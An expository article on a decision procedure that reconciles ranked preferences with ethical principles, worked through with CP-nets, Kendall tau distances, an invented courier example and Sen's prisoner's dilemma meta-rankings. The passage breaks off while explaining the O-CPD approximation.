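# Decision procedures that reconcile ranked preferences with ethical principles through compromise options

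## Two rankings of the same options, and a procedure for choosing between them

People rank their options by how much they would like each one. Ethical principles that bear on the same choice also rank those options, often in a different order. Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, introduce the problem with a driver who would like to get home as fast as possible, while laws and social norms favour a lower speed. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, mention a hiring committee whose members must reconcile their preferences among the candidates with laws and guidelines on diversity.

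A compromise procedure starts by comparing the two rankings as wholes. If they are similar enough, the decider takes the option he or she likes best. If they are not, the decider gives up the first choice and takes the most preferred option that comes close enough to what ethics recommends. This differs from always taking the option that the principles put first, and from treating the principles as a list of prohibitions and choosing by preference among whatever remains.

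### The procedure in outline

The decider may be a person, or a program that chooses on a person's behalf. In the version that Rossi and Mattei summarise, the steps are these:

1. Write down two rankings of the same options: the decider's own (the *preference ordering*) and the one that follows from the principles (the *ethical ordering*).
2. Measure how far apart the two orderings are. The usual yardstick, the Kendall tau distance, is a count of the pairs of options that the orderings rank in opposite ways.
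3. If the distance stays within a limit fixed beforehand, the *ordering threshold*, take the option at the top of the preference ordering.
4. If the distance exceeds that limit, go down the preference ordering and stop at the first option that lies close enough to the *ethical optimum*, the option at the top of the ethical ordering. A separate limit, the *option threshold*, fixes what counts as close enough. The option at which the search stops is the *compromise option*.

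Step 3 tests whole rankings, while step 4 tests single options. A decider who passes step 3 takes their first choice even if another option is first in the ethical ranking, and a decider who fails it can still end up with something short of the ethical optimum. This is milder than some descriptions of the procedure. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), a one-page conference abstract, states that ethical principles should override preferences where the two conflict. Taken literally, that would leave no room for compromise, so "conflict" presumably means a conflict too large to tolerate. Rossi and Mattei also leave open whether a system would only suggest the more ethical option or enforce it.

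The artificial intelligence researchers Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and K. Brent Venable worked out the procedure in 2017 and 2018. They drew on earlier work by three of them, *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017), which took up the economist Amartya Sen's idea of a meta-ranking, a ranking of preference orderings by their morality, and proposed to base it on distance from a moral ordering. The one-page abstract followed at a conference in New Orleans in February 2018. In *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, Rossi and Loreggia (2019) refer to a "value alignment procedure" and cite a chapter on it that the four wrote for a 2018 book on AI safety.

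### A courier with eight options

An invented courier will serve as the example throughout. The courier has a delivery to make and three things to decide: the speed (fast or slow), the route (short or long) and the hour (night or day). Each of these is a *feature*. An *option* is one complete way of making the delivery, with a value for every feature, such as driving fast, by the short route, at night. Three features with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options:

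- fast, short, night
- fast, short, day
- fast, long, night
- fast, long, day
- slow, short, night
- slow, short, day
- slow, long, night
- slow, long, day

The courier prefers fast to slow, short to long, and night to day, because the roads are empty at night. Each preference holds regardless of the other two features. A real courier would probably have more complicated preferences, and might, for example, care about the route only in daytime traffic. But the simple version already produces most of the difficulties the procedure has to handle.

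One could ask the courier to sort eight options, but ten two-valued features give 1,024 options and thirty give more than a billion. Researchers in this field therefore look for ways to describe a ranking without listing every option.

### Complete and incomplete orderings

An ordering is *complete* if it ranks every option against every other. The courier's eight options form 28 pairs, so a complete ordering ranks all 28. An *incomplete* ordering (mathematicians call it a partial order) leaves some pairs unranked, and the two options in an unranked pair are *incomparable* in that ordering. Both kinds must be consistent, meaning that if one option ranks above a second and the second ranks above a third, the first must rank above the third, and no option can rank above itself.

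The courier has a firm preference about every feature, but these preferences do not fully order the eight options. Fast-short-night is clearly the best and slow-long-day clearly the worst. However, fast-short-day has the better speed and slow-short-night has the better hour, and the courier's three preferences do not determine which matters more. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011), first published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2004, makes the general point that separate preferences over separate features carry no information about trade-offs between them. If the best combination is unavailable and each runner-up has one good value and one bad one, such preferences do not determine which runner-up is better. To decide, one would have to ask how much speed the courier would give up to drive at night.

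For preferences as simple as the courier's, one option ranks above another if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. This ranks 19 of the 28 pairs and leaves nine incomparable. In three of the nine, both options have exactly one disliked value, and in another three, both have exactly two. In the remaining three, one option has one disliked value and the other option has the other two. For example, fast-long-night has the wrong route, while slow-short-day has the wrong speed and the wrong hour. Counting disliked values would favour fast-long-night, but the courier never said that they all count equally.

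A *linearisation* of an incomplete ranking is a complete ranking that keeps every existing comparison and orders the pairs left open. The courier's ordering has 48 linearisations. This matters in step 4 of the procedure because searching down the preference ordering one option at a time requires some order for trying incomparable options, and different linearisations can put different options first.

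Calling two options "equally good" is a strong claim that can lead to contradiction. Unlike calling them "incomparable", it means that someone has compared them and found a tie. Boutilier and colleagues give an example using letters, which is easier to follow with clothes. Suppose a man is indifferent between a red and a blue jacket, all else equal, and wants his hat to match his jacket. He then prefers a red jacket with a red hat to a red jacket with a blue hat. That second outfit ties with a blue jacket and blue hat, because only the jacket differs. He prefers the all-blue outfit to a blue jacket with a red hat, which ties with the all-red outfit for the same reason. It follows that he prefers the all-red outfit to itself. There would be no contradiction if he had left the jackets unranked instead of declaring a tie.

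### How a CP-net describes an ordering

The procedure represents both orderings as *CP-nets* (conditional preference networks). A CP-net is a compact set of statements of the form "given this, I prefer that, all else equal", which together determine an ordering of all the options. Boutilier and colleagues explain "all else equal" with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. While shopping for furniture with his wife, Hansson said that a round table was better than a square one. He meant only that a round table was better than a square one of about the same height, wood, finish and price.

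Boutilier and colleagues illustrate the construction with a dinner whose features, unlike those in the courier's case, depend on one another. The features are the main course (meat or fish), the soup (fish or vegetable) and the wine (white or red).

The first step in building the net is to identify each feature's *parent features*, the other features that affect the preference over its values. The diner prefers meat to fish as a main course whatever else is served, so the main course has no parents. The preference over soups depends on the main course, because the diner does not want fish twice. The preference over wines depends on the soup. An arrow runs from each parent to the feature that depends on it, in this case from main course to soup and from soup to wine. A net is *acyclic* if no path along the arrows returns to its starting point.

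Each feature then gets a *preference table*, with one line for every combination of values that its parents can take:

| Feature | Given | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | (nothing) | meat over fish |
| Soup | meat | fish soup over vegetable soup |
| Soup | fish | vegetable soup over fish soup |
| Wine | fish soup | white over red |
| Wine | vegetable soup | red over white |

The table's five lines give an ordering of the eight dinners by way of *worsening flips*. A worsening flip changes one feature to a value that the table ranks lower, given the current values of that feature's parents, and leaves the other features unchanged. For example, in a dinner of meat, vegetable soup and red wine, replacing the red wine with white is a worsening flip, because the soup is vegetable. Replacing the meat with fish in the resulting dinner is another. One option is better than another exactly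 when a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second, so meat with vegetable soup and red wine is better than fish with vegetable soup and white wine. The *induced ordering* is the set of all such comparisons.

The induced ordering for this dinner is almost complete. Boutilier and colleagues find that only two complete rankings are consistent with the five lines, and these differ only in how they rank meat with vegetable soup and white wine against fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The courier's ordering has the same number of features and options but leaves nine pairs unranked, because no arrows connect the courier's features and so none of them has a parent. Loreggia and colleagues call nets of this kind separable and argue that they leave more pairs unranked than any others over the same features.

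Arrows have the side effect of making the parent matter more than the child. In a smaller version of the dinner, with only soup and wine, the diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup and wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. Fish soup with the wrong wine then ranks above vegetable soup with the right wine, although nobody said that soup matters more, a result Boutilier and colleagues call somewhat surprising. In the same way, an ethical principle about speed that is conditional on the hour would make the hour matter more than the speed, whether or not whoever wrote it intended that.

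### Finding the best option in one sweep

Steps 3 and 4 of the procedure each need the best option in an ordering, the decider's first choice in one case and the ethical optimum in the other. An acyclic CP-net has exactly one best option, which can be found without search. Boutilier and colleagues call the method a forward sweep. It starts with the features that have no parents and gives each its preferred value. It then follows the arrows, giving every other feature the value its table ranks first for the values already given to its parents. For the dinner this yields meat, then fish soup, then white wine. The courier's net has no arrows, so the sweep just takes the preferred value of each of the three features, which gives fast, short and night.

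To prove that this works, we can take any option and go through its features in the same order, changing each to its best value given its parents. No change makes the option worse, and the final option is the same wherever we start, so it is at least as good as every other. The work grows only in proportion to the number of features, while the number of options can double with each new feature.

The sweep also works when circumstances have fixed some of the values. If there is only red wine in the house, one holds the wine at red and sweeps through the rest, which gives meat, fish soup and red wine. The diner keeps the soup and accepts the wrong wine because the soup is the parent. If the courier's depot opens only in the daytime, the best remaining option is fast-short-day.

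Not every task with a CP-net is this easy. If the arrows form cycles, the statements can contradict each other, and Loreggia and colleagues note that finding a best option is then NP-hard in general, which means no known method stays fast as the nets grow. Even without cycles, working out which of two given options is better can take a great deal of computation. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable warn in their 2017 paper that this may be unacceptable for a machine that has little time to decide between two options with catastrophic effects. They add that CP-nets cannot represent every possible ordering. An ethical ordering in this form may therefore only approximate what the principles require.

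### Two ethical orderings for the courier

The ethical ordering of the courier's options depends on what is in the van. The courier does not choose the cargo, and giving each cargo its own ethical ordering is simpler than making the cargo a feature in a CP-net with an arrow to the speed.

With *urgent medicines* on board, the ethical ranking puts fast above slow because a patient is waiting, short above long, and day above night because a van at night wakes the residents. It differs from the courier's ranking only on the hour. With *ordinary parcels*, nobody is waiting for anything very important, and slow driving is safer for people in the street. The ethical ranking then puts slow above fast, short above long, and day above night, so it differs from the courier's on both speed and hour. Both ethical rankings include a preference about the route partly because the standard form of a CP-net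 requires a preference for every feature. They put short above long because a short route keeps the van off more streets.

The forward sweep gives fast-short-day as the ethical optimum for medicines and slow-short-day as the ethical optimum for parcels. For each option, the table lists the features that have the less favoured value under each of the three orderings.

| Option | Courier | Ethics, medicines | Ethics, parcels |
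|---|---|---|---|
| fast, short, night | none | hour | speed, hour |
| fast, short, day | hour | none | speed |
| fast, long, night | route | route, hour | speed, route, hour |
| fast, long, day | route, hour | route | speed, route |
| slow, short, night | speed | speed, hour | hour |
| slow, short, day | speed, hour | speed | none |
| slow, long, night | speed, route | speed, route, hour | route, hour |
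| slow, long, day | speed, route, hour | speed, route | route |

None of the three nets has any arrows, so the columns give the orderings directly. An option ranks above another if its entry contains fewer features, all of which are also in the other's entry. Two options are incomparable if each entry contains a feature that the other lacks.

When the van carries medicines, the only option ethically better than the courier's favourite, fast-short-night, is the same trip by day. When it carries parcels, three options are better: the same trip by day, the same trip at low speed, and the trip with both changes. Only fast-long-night is ethically worse than the favourite in that case. The other three options, all by the long route, are incomparable with the favourite, so even the ethical ordering for parcels does not determine whether a fast, short trip at night is worse than a slow, long one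 by day.

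## Treating ethical principles as a ranking

Changing the courier's cargo from medicines to parcels changed the ethical ordering of the same eight trips. In *Moral Preferences*, a set of slides for a talk, Rossi defines an ethical theory in much this way, as a function that takes a context and returns a partial order over actions. Rossi adds that preferences define something similar. If so, existing methods for storing and searching preferences should work for ethics too.

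Ethical principles may not form a ranking. Many moral rules are prohibitions, and a prohibition does not put acts in order. Even a theory that does rank acts may not settle what people should do when its ranking conflicts with their own preferences. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's ethical preferences from their subjective ones. According to *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), an essay on Sen's criticism of narrow economic rationality, Sen objected that Harsanyi's scheme gives no basis for choosing when the two orderings conflict. Sen proposed ranking the orderings themselves.

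### Sen's ranking of rankings

The 2017 paper by Loreggia and colleagues traces the idea to Sen's *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974) and his claim that morality requires judgement among preferences. Under the usual economic standard, preferences are rational if they are consistent. A selfish or cruel ordering can meet that standard, so criticising it on moral grounds requires comparing it with other orderings the person might have had. These comparisons produce a ranking of orderings, or meta-ranking. According to *Moral commitment and rational cooperation* (2009), a chapter in a book on environmental policy, the meta-ranking rests on an underlying structure of moral considerations.

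Sen applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. In this game the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can cooperate (C) by keeping silent or defect (D) by confessing. Outcomes are written with the prisoner's own act first, so DC means "I defect and the other cooperates". Brown (2011), in *Intersubjectivity, The Theory of Moral Sentiments and the Prisoners’ Dilemma*, gives illustrative payoffs of 4 for DC, 3 for CC, 2 for DD and 1 for CD. Defecting yields one unit more whatever the other prisoner does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). Both therefore defect and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. However, Brown reports a consensus in the experimental literature that real players cooperate about half the time when they play the game once.

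Sen's argument works by varying the prisoners' preferences. Suppose that the orderings in question are these three:

| Ordering | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma | DC | CC | DD | CD |
| Assurance | CC | DC | DD | CD |
| Other-regarding | CC | CD | DC | DD |

A prisoner with the assurance ordering prefers to cooperate if the other prisoner does, but not to be the only one cooperating. Two such prisoners can settle on CC or DD, depending on what each expects the other to do. A prisoner with the other-regarding ordering cooperates whatever the other does. If both prisoners act on that ordering, they reach CC, which is better than DD even by the dilemma ordering they started with. A natural meta-ranking, assumed here to be Sen's, puts the other-regarding ordering first, the assurance ordering second and the dilemma ordering last.

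Game theorists have a standard reply to such proposals, which Brown takes from Ken Binmore. Changing the payoffs changes the game, so showing that cooperation is rational in the new game doesn't show that it is rational in the old one. This reply works well against theories in which guilt or sympathy replaces the prisoner's original preferences, but less well against a meta-ranking, because a prisoner can keep the dilemma ordering while judging another ordering morally better. The prisoner then needs a reason to act on the better ordering. *Rationality and morality* (1977), an abstract from the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, rejects Sen's account partly for a related reason. It argues that a moral ordering of preferences does not resolve the conflict between what is best for the individual and what is best for the group, and creates a new one between rationality and what is best for the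 individual. The new conflict is presumably that a prisoner who follows the other-regarding ordering acts rationally by that ordering but does worse for himself.

This dispute matters less for the compromise procedure than it did for Sen, because the procedure is not meant to prove that moral behaviour is rational. It takes the decider's ordering and the ethical ordering as given. The only idea it uses from Sen is that one can judge a whole ordering as better or worse.

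### Distance from a moral ordering

Loreggia, Rossi and Venable were interested in how people's preferences change gradually through contact with others. Telling whether a change is an improvement requires comparing the old ordering with the new one. To do this, they fix one CP-net as the "moral CP-net", measure how far every other CP-net is from it, and count the closer ones as more moral.

We can apply this to the prisoners by taking the other-regarding ordering as the reference and counting the pairs of outcomes that each other ordering reverses (the Kendall tau distance before scaling). Four outcomes form six pairs. The assurance ordering reverses two of them, because it puts both DC and DD above CD. The dilemma ordering reverses the same two and also puts DC above CC. Ranking the three orderings by their distances of 0, 2 and 3 reproduces the meta-ranking.

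In one of Brown's examples, based on work by Robert Frank, guilt subtracts two units from the payoff for defecting. In the other, based on work by David Sally, sympathy adds two units to the payoff for cooperating. Both produce another ordering to test, CC, DC, CD, DD, which reverses only one pair in the reference ordering. This places the guilty or sympathetic prisoner between the other-regarding prisoner and the one who wants assurance, which seems about right.

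The agreement with Sen is weaker evidence than it looks, because the choice of reference guaranteed that the other-regarding ordering would come first, so the distance determined only the order of the other two. Counterexamples are also easy to find. Suppose a prisoner ranks the outcomes DC, CC, CD, DD, as players do in the game of chicken. He defects if he expects the other to cooperate, and cooperates only to avoid both defecting. His ordering reverses two of the six pairs, as many as the assurance ordering does, so the distance ranks the two equally. Yet many people would think it worse to exploit a willing partner than to refuse to be exploited, and a meta-ranking can put the assurance ordering higher for that reason.

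Choosing a different reference ordering does not solve the problem. The reference is at distance zero from itself and always comes first, so the other-regarding ordering would no longer rank first. One could count some reversals more heavily, but then somebody would have to defend the moral judgement in the weights. With an ordering threshold of two reversed pairs, the compromise procedure would let both prisoners aim for their first choice, which is mutual cooperation for one and successful exploitation for the other.

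The underlying limitation is that a single reference contains very little information. Four outcomes have 24 complete orderings, so unweighted distance can generate only 24 different meta-rankings, one for each choice of reference. There are about 6 × 10²³ ways to rank 24 orderings without ties. Someone ranking the orderings directly could also put two jointly at the top, or decline to compare them. For example, one might admire both the other-regarding prisoner and the sympathetic one and see no reason to choose between them, but measuring distance from either would rank the other lower.

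### Which formalism suits which ethical theory

An ethical ordering has to be written down before anyone can measure distance from it, and CP-nets are only one way to do that. Loreggia and colleagues match several families of ethical theory with formalisms that computer scientists already use for constraints and preferences. The courier with ordinary parcels can show how they differ.

A *hard constraint* rules out certain combinations of values. The paper suggests hard constraints for deontological theories, which classify acts as permissible, impermissible or obligatory. An act is impermissible if it violates a constraint, permissible if it is one of several acts that satisfy them all, and obligatory if it is the only one that does. A ban on driving fast with parcels leaves the courier four permissible trips. If we add bans on the long route and on night driving, only slow-short-day remains,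 so it becomes obligatory.

Loreggia and colleagues have Kant's theory in mind here, and they concede that his criteria look nothing like a list of forbidden combinations. Asking whether everyone could act on the same principle is different from checking a speed and an hour against a table. They suggest writing separate sets of constraints for separate domains. This seems workable, but a person has to do the Kantian reasoning beforehand and give the machine only the results.

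*Soft constraints* give each combination a degree instead of a pass or a fail. In the *weighted* version, every combination has a penalty, and the best option has the lowest total. This suits utilitarianism, since maximising utility can be restated as minimising the penalty. In the *fuzzy* version, every combination has a score between 0 and 1, and an option's overall score is the lowest of its scores. This suits the view that a serious violation in one respect spoils the whole act, and engineers use the fuzzy version in safety-critical applications for a similar reason.

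To use invented numbers, suppose that with parcels on board, driving fast has a penalty of 5, driving at night 4 and taking the long route 2. On the fuzzy scale, the same three choices score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Everything else has no penalty and scores 1.

| Trip with parcels | Under a ban on fast driving | Total cost | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow, short, day | permitted | 0 | 1 |
| slow, long, day | permitted | 2 | 0.8 |
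| slow, short, night | permitted | 4 | 0.5 |
| fast, short, day | forbidden | 5 | 0.3 |
| slow, long, night | permitted | 6 | 0.5 |
| fast, long, day | forbidden | 7 | 0.3 |
| fast, short, night | forbidden | 9 | 0.3 |
| fast, long, night | forbidden | 11 | 0.3 |

The weighted and fuzzy versions rank fast-short-day and slow-long-night differently. The weighted version adds up the faults and favours the fast trip, because the slow trip's two moderate faults outweigh the fast trip's single large one. The fuzzy version counts only the worst fault, so it favours the slow trip. It also scores all four fast trips the same, which gives a courier who has already decided to speed no further ethical reason to avoid the night.

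The costs also make it possible to compare two trips that the CP-net for parcels left unranked. A fast, short trip at night costs 9 and a slow, long one by day costs 2, so the slow one is better. But someone first had to decide that speeding is a little worse than waking the neighbours and two and a half times as bad as a detour. Loreggia and colleagues point out that numbers can be cumbersome even for everyday preferences, and may be more so for ethics. Some ethical theories rank acts without specifying how much better one is than another. Following the philosopher William MacAskill, they call these theories ordinal, and they recommend CP-nets for them. CP-nets also allow a principle to depend on circumstances. Loreggia and colleagues take the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several) as a sign that people's moral judgements do depend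 on context, sometimes for no very clear reason.

Another choice is how to combine several ethical judgements into one. The paper raises the question of whether two judgements combined should ever count as more ethical than either alone. Neither adding costs nor taking the lowest score allows this, because an additional consideration can only leave an option where it was or make it worse. A moral view on which a kindness partly makes up for a wrong would need a different rule.

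### What happens to a prohibition

A ranking that represents a prohibition as a low position does not record where the line between right and wrong falls. The CP-net for parcels puts slow above fast, but it does not indicate that driving fast is forbidden. Two moralists could rank the eight trips identically even if one condemned only fast-long-night and the other condemned everything except slow-short-day. Because the procedure uses only their rankings, it would treat their views as the same.

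Rossi's slides include a butler robot that should prepare dinner but should not cook the cat if there is nothing in the fridge. Suppose the robot ranks dishes, with the cat at the very bottom. If every other dish is unavailable, a search for the best available option will return the cat. A hard constraint against cooking the cat would correctly leave no permissible dish. The designer can repair the ranking by adding "serve no dinner" to the list of options, but only if they think of the problem first.

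The weighted costs in the table rank a forbidden trip, fast-short-day, above a permitted one, slow-long-night. The procedure can also accept a forbidden trip as a compromise. Fast-short-day and slow-long-day each differ from the ethical optimum in one feature, so both are acceptable compromises if the option threshold allows one differing feature, even though only fast-short-day breaks the ban on speeding. A philosopher who believes in side constraints, limits on action that no amount of benefit can outweigh, will reject this.

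Soft constraints can preserve a ban by giving the forbidden act an infinite penalty or a score of zero, but all forbidden trips then tie at the bottom. Hard constraints have the same drawback, so neither can guide a courier who is going to speed anyway toward at least doing it by day. A standard CP-net has no value that means "never", so the simplest remedy is probably to delete the forbidden options with hard constraints and then rank the rest. Rossi's slides list constraints alongside preference orderings as a way to exclude unacceptable options.

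### Orderings that no CP-net produces

Loreggia and colleagues note that soft constraints, unlike CP-nets, can represent any partial order. They do not specify which orderings CP-nets cannot represent, but a large class of them is easy to identify.

If a CP-net induces a complete ordering, any two options next to each other in it differ in exactly one feature. A chain of worsening flips must lead from the better option to the worse one. Any option along the way would rank between the two, and no option does, so the chain has only one flip, which changes a single feature.

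The ordering by total cost in the table fails this test because its second and third trips, slow-long-day and slow-short-night, differ in both route and hour. No arrangement of arrows and preference tables can produce it. With two features of two values each, there are 24 complete orderings of the four options, and only eight of them pass.

The same limit applies to Sen's example. The two features are the prisoner's own act and the other prisoner's act. The assurance ordering passes the test because each step down from CC to DC to DD to CD changes one person's act, but the dilemma ordering fails because the step from CC to DD changes both. The nearest CP-net to the dilemma ordering has no arrows and two unconditional preferences, one for defecting and one for the other prisoner cooperating. It leaves CC and DD incomparable, although the dilemma is that both prisoners prefer CC to DD and end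 up with DD.

A CP-net cannot fully express the other-regarding ordering either, because it cannot capture the step from CD to DC. The nearest CP-net contains the preferences that I cooperate and that the other cooperates, but leaves CD and DC unranked. The ordering of the guilty or sympathetic prisoner has the same nearest net, so a "moral CP-net" cannot distinguish the ordering at the top of Sen's meta-ranking from a somewhat less generous one. The comparison still holds in this instance, since the assurance net reverses one pair relative to the other-regarding net and the dilemma net reverses two. But both counts ignore the unranked pairs, which a distance must also account for.

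### Learning an ethical ordering from judgements about queues

Any formalism needs a source for the moral ordering it represents. Rossi's slides describe moral orderings as even harder to elicit from people than preferences. Hand-written rules work only in very narrow domains, and a system that learns by watching people could miss basic principles. Loreggia and colleagues add that a learned model may be unable to explain why it rates one act above another, and that it inherits any bias in its training data.

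Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) combine the two approaches in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, a study of queue-jumping that fits people's moral judgements into a preference network that others can inspect. They recruited 407 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three queues: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In one deli scenario, a customer eating soup has dropped his spoon, and participants judged whether he may ask for another without waiting in line.

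Participants also estimated how likely such a situation was and how the queue-jumping would affect the person doing it, the people at the front, middle and end of the line, and everyone taken together. The researchers also asked what would happen if people could always jump the queue for that reason, to test for *universalisation*, which means judging an act by imagining that everyone felt free to do it.

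The share of people who approved of queue-jumping varied by degrees from one scenario to the next, whereas people who simply applied the rule against it would have rejected every case. A more refined rule, which lets people go to the front unless they want the queue's main service, also failed to explain this pattern. Of the estimates, the one about everyone doing the same correlated most strongly with the verdict. The benefit to the queue-jumper had no detectable influence on the verdict. Half of the participants gave their estimates before their verdicts and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference in any of the 25 scenarios.

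To represent these judgements, the team extended CP-nets to *SEP-nets*, named for their scenario, evaluation and preference variables. The scenario variables describe the situation, here the place and the reason for jumping the queue. Unlike in a standard CP-net, nobody has to state a preference over them. The evaluation variables hold estimates of harm, benefit and so on, which depend on the scenario. The preference variable is the verdict on whether to allow the queue-jumping. It depends on the estimates and also directly on the place, since people sometimes seem to apply a rule for airports without weighing the consequences. Options from different scenarios are incomparable. A single SEP-net can express what required two ethical orderings in the courier example, one for each cargo.

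The team then tested how well such a net predicts a participant's verdict from the place, the reason and that participant's own estimates. They divided the answers into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. The simpler of their two nets sorts each estimate into one of four bands and looks up the most common verdict among the training answers in that band. The other uses a separate support vector machine, a standard method for sorting cases into two classes, for each estimate. In both nets, a preference table combines the separate results by something close to a majority vote, and the usual verdict for that place breaks ties.

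Both nets did slightly better than XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. A single support vector machine did much worse than the net built out of them. These comparisons deserve some caution because the team ran the competing methods at their default settings, and appears to have used all the answers, including those on which it later tested the nets, to decide which arrows the nets should have. Either choice could easily explain the narrow lead over XGBoost. The result does support the claim that a structure people can read and check can predict as well as one they can't, at least for the simpler net, which also took far less time to train.

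The queue study is not yet ready to supply ethical orderings for the compromise procedure. Its nets contain one preference variable with two values, so they rank only two options in any given scenario, while the courier needs a ranking of eight. The team acknowledges that more preference variables would make the nets considerably more complex. It also leaves extending distance measures to SEP-nets for future work, and the procedure needs such a measure for its second step.

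The preference table also discards information about disagreement. If 55 per cent of people accept an act and 45 per cent reject it, the table contains the same line as it would for a unanimous verdict. A probabilistic CP-net could preserve the split by assigning probabilities to several orderings. Loreggia and colleagues suggest using such nets to represent uncertainty about what is moral, with learning shifting the probability until a single ordering has all of it. More answers about queues could probably never justify that degree of certainty. Awad and colleagues describe their work as descriptive ethics, a study of what people think is right, and 301 people recruited online may agree and still be mistaken.

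## Measuring the distance between two rankings

The second step of the compromise procedure measures the difference between two rankings as a single number, usually the Kendall tau distance. For complete rankings, *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) gives the standard scaling, which divides the number of pairs that the two rankings order oppositely by n(n − 1)/2, the total number of pairs among n options. Identical rankings then have distance 0, and exact opposites have distance 1. *Towards Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (2013) interprets such a number as the probability that two people's preferences disagree about a random pair of options.

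The courier's ordering and both ethical orderings leave nine of their 28 pairs unranked, so the count needs a rule for unranked pairs.

### Pairs that only one ordering ranks

In their paper on distances between CP-nets, Loreggia and colleagues adapt a rule that Ronald Fagin and others devised for rankings with ties. Each pair of options adds one of three amounts to the distance:

- 0 if both orderings rank the pair the same way, or if neither ranks it
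- 1 if they rank it in opposite ways
- a penalty p if one ordering ranks it and the other does not

The penalty, p, must be at least 0.5 and less than 1. The lower limit comes from the triangle inequality, which requires that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. Suppose there are only two options, a night trip and a day trip. One courier prefers night, a second leaves the pair unranked, and a third prefers day. The first and third are at distance 1 from each other, and each is at distance p from the second. Going from the first to the third through the second therefore covers a distance of 2p, which is less than 1 whenever p is below 0.5. With a penalty of 0.3, two couriers could each be 0.3 from the same ethical ordering but 1 from each other.

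At the upper limit, p = 1, leaving a pair unranked would add as much to the distance as contradicting the other ordering. Keeping p below 1 also ensures that each CP-net has a single farthest CP-net, at least among nets that can share an order of features (explained below).

Within these limits, the choice of p is a matter of judgement. A value of 0.5 can naturally be read as the chance that an undecided person who tossed a coin would contradict the other ordering. By the same reasoning, a pair that neither ordering ranks should also add 0.5, since two coin tosses disagree half the time. But the definition adds nothing for such pairs, so shared indecision counts as agreement.

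Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, use the same kind of count for rankings with ties. Incomparable options behave differently from ties. If one option ties with a second and the second with a third, the first must tie with the third. But the courier cannot rank fast-short-day against slow-short-night, or slow-short-night against fast-long-day, and still clearly prefers fast-short-day to fast-long-day. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* makes this point generally. It also treats incomplete preferences more leniently, letting voters accept without penalty any order that does not contradict their preferences. That seems reasonable in a search for a ranking that many voters can live with, but a penalty of zero violates the triangle inequality when the count is used as a distance.

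Loreggia and colleagues scale the result by dividing it by the number of pairs ranked in at least one of the two orderings. Dividing by all 28 pairs would give a distance of only 19/28, or 0.68, between the courier's ordering and its exact opposite, because nine pairs are unranked in both.

We now add the unranked pairs to the comparison of the prisoners' CP-nets, with p = 0.5. The assurance net reverses one pair of the other-regarding net and ranks one pair that the other-regarding net leaves open, so its distance from that net is 1.5/6, or 0.25. The dilemma net reverses two pairs, and two other pairs have a ranking in only one of the nets, so its distance is 3/6, or 0.5. The order of the three nets is the same as before.

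### The courier's distances

Sorting the 28 pairs by the features on which the two options differ makes it easier to compare the courier's ordering with the ethical ordering for medicines. This gives seven groups of four pairs each.

| The two options differ in | Opposite rankings | Only one ordering ranks them | Same ranking | Neither ranks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Route | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
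| Hour | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed and route | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Speed and hour | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Route and hour | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

The penalty applies in the row for speed and hour because each ordering ranks a pair of trips that the other leaves open, even though these rankings don't contradict each other. The courier prefers a fast trip at night to a slow one by day, which the ethical ordering leaves unranked because each trip has one ethical fault. The ethical ordering puts a fast trip by day above a slow one at night, which the courier leaves unranked because each trip has one feature the courier dislikes.

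With p = 0.5, the total is 4 + 10 × 0.5 = 9. Since 24 pairs are ranked by at least one ordering, the distance is 9/24, or 0.375. For parcels, where the orderings conflict on both speed and hour, ten pairs are ranked in opposite ways and another ten are ranked by only one ordering. The total is 10 + 10 × 0.5 = 15, so the distance is 15/24, or 0.625.

More than half of the total for medicines comes from the penalty, so the result depends heavily on p. At p = 0.9 the distance for medicines rises to 13/24, or 0.54. The courier's first choice would then fail an ordering threshold of 0.5, which it passes at p = 0.5. Loreggia and colleagues use p = 0.5 in their experiments, and all the figures below use the same value.

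### Why the exact distance takes so long

Counting pairs is fast once the two rankings are written out. Bansal and Fernández-Baca give two methods for rankings with ties, both with running times that grow only slightly faster than the number of options. CP-nets are harder because of the number of options. Nine two-valued features already give 512 options and 130,816 pairs, and working out from the tables how a single pair ranks can also be slow.

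Loreggia and colleagues also offer a proof that no fast method can even tell whether the distance is zero, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Such a method would determine whether two CP-nets induce the same ordering, a problem that earlier researchers had shown to be NP-complete. The argument seems too strong for the acyclic nets that the procedure uses. In an acyclic net, the preference tables directly rank any two options that differ in a single feature. Two such nets therefore induce the same ordering exactly when their tables match, after removing parents that make no difference, and comparing tables is quick. Elsewhere in the paper, Loreggia and colleagues call the difficulty of computing the distance a conjecture, which is the safer description.

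Either way, they wanted something faster, and proposed two approximations that work directly from the tables.

### O-CPD, which needs an order of features

O-CPD, short for *O-legal CP-net distance*, turns both orderings into complete rankings and takes the ordinary Kendall tau distance between them. The rankings depend on an order of the features, the same for both nets, in which every parent comes before the features that depend on it. Nets that share such an order are called *O-legal*. The options are then sorted like words in a dictionary. Those with the preferred value of the first feature come before all the others, the second feature sorts the options within each group, and so on.

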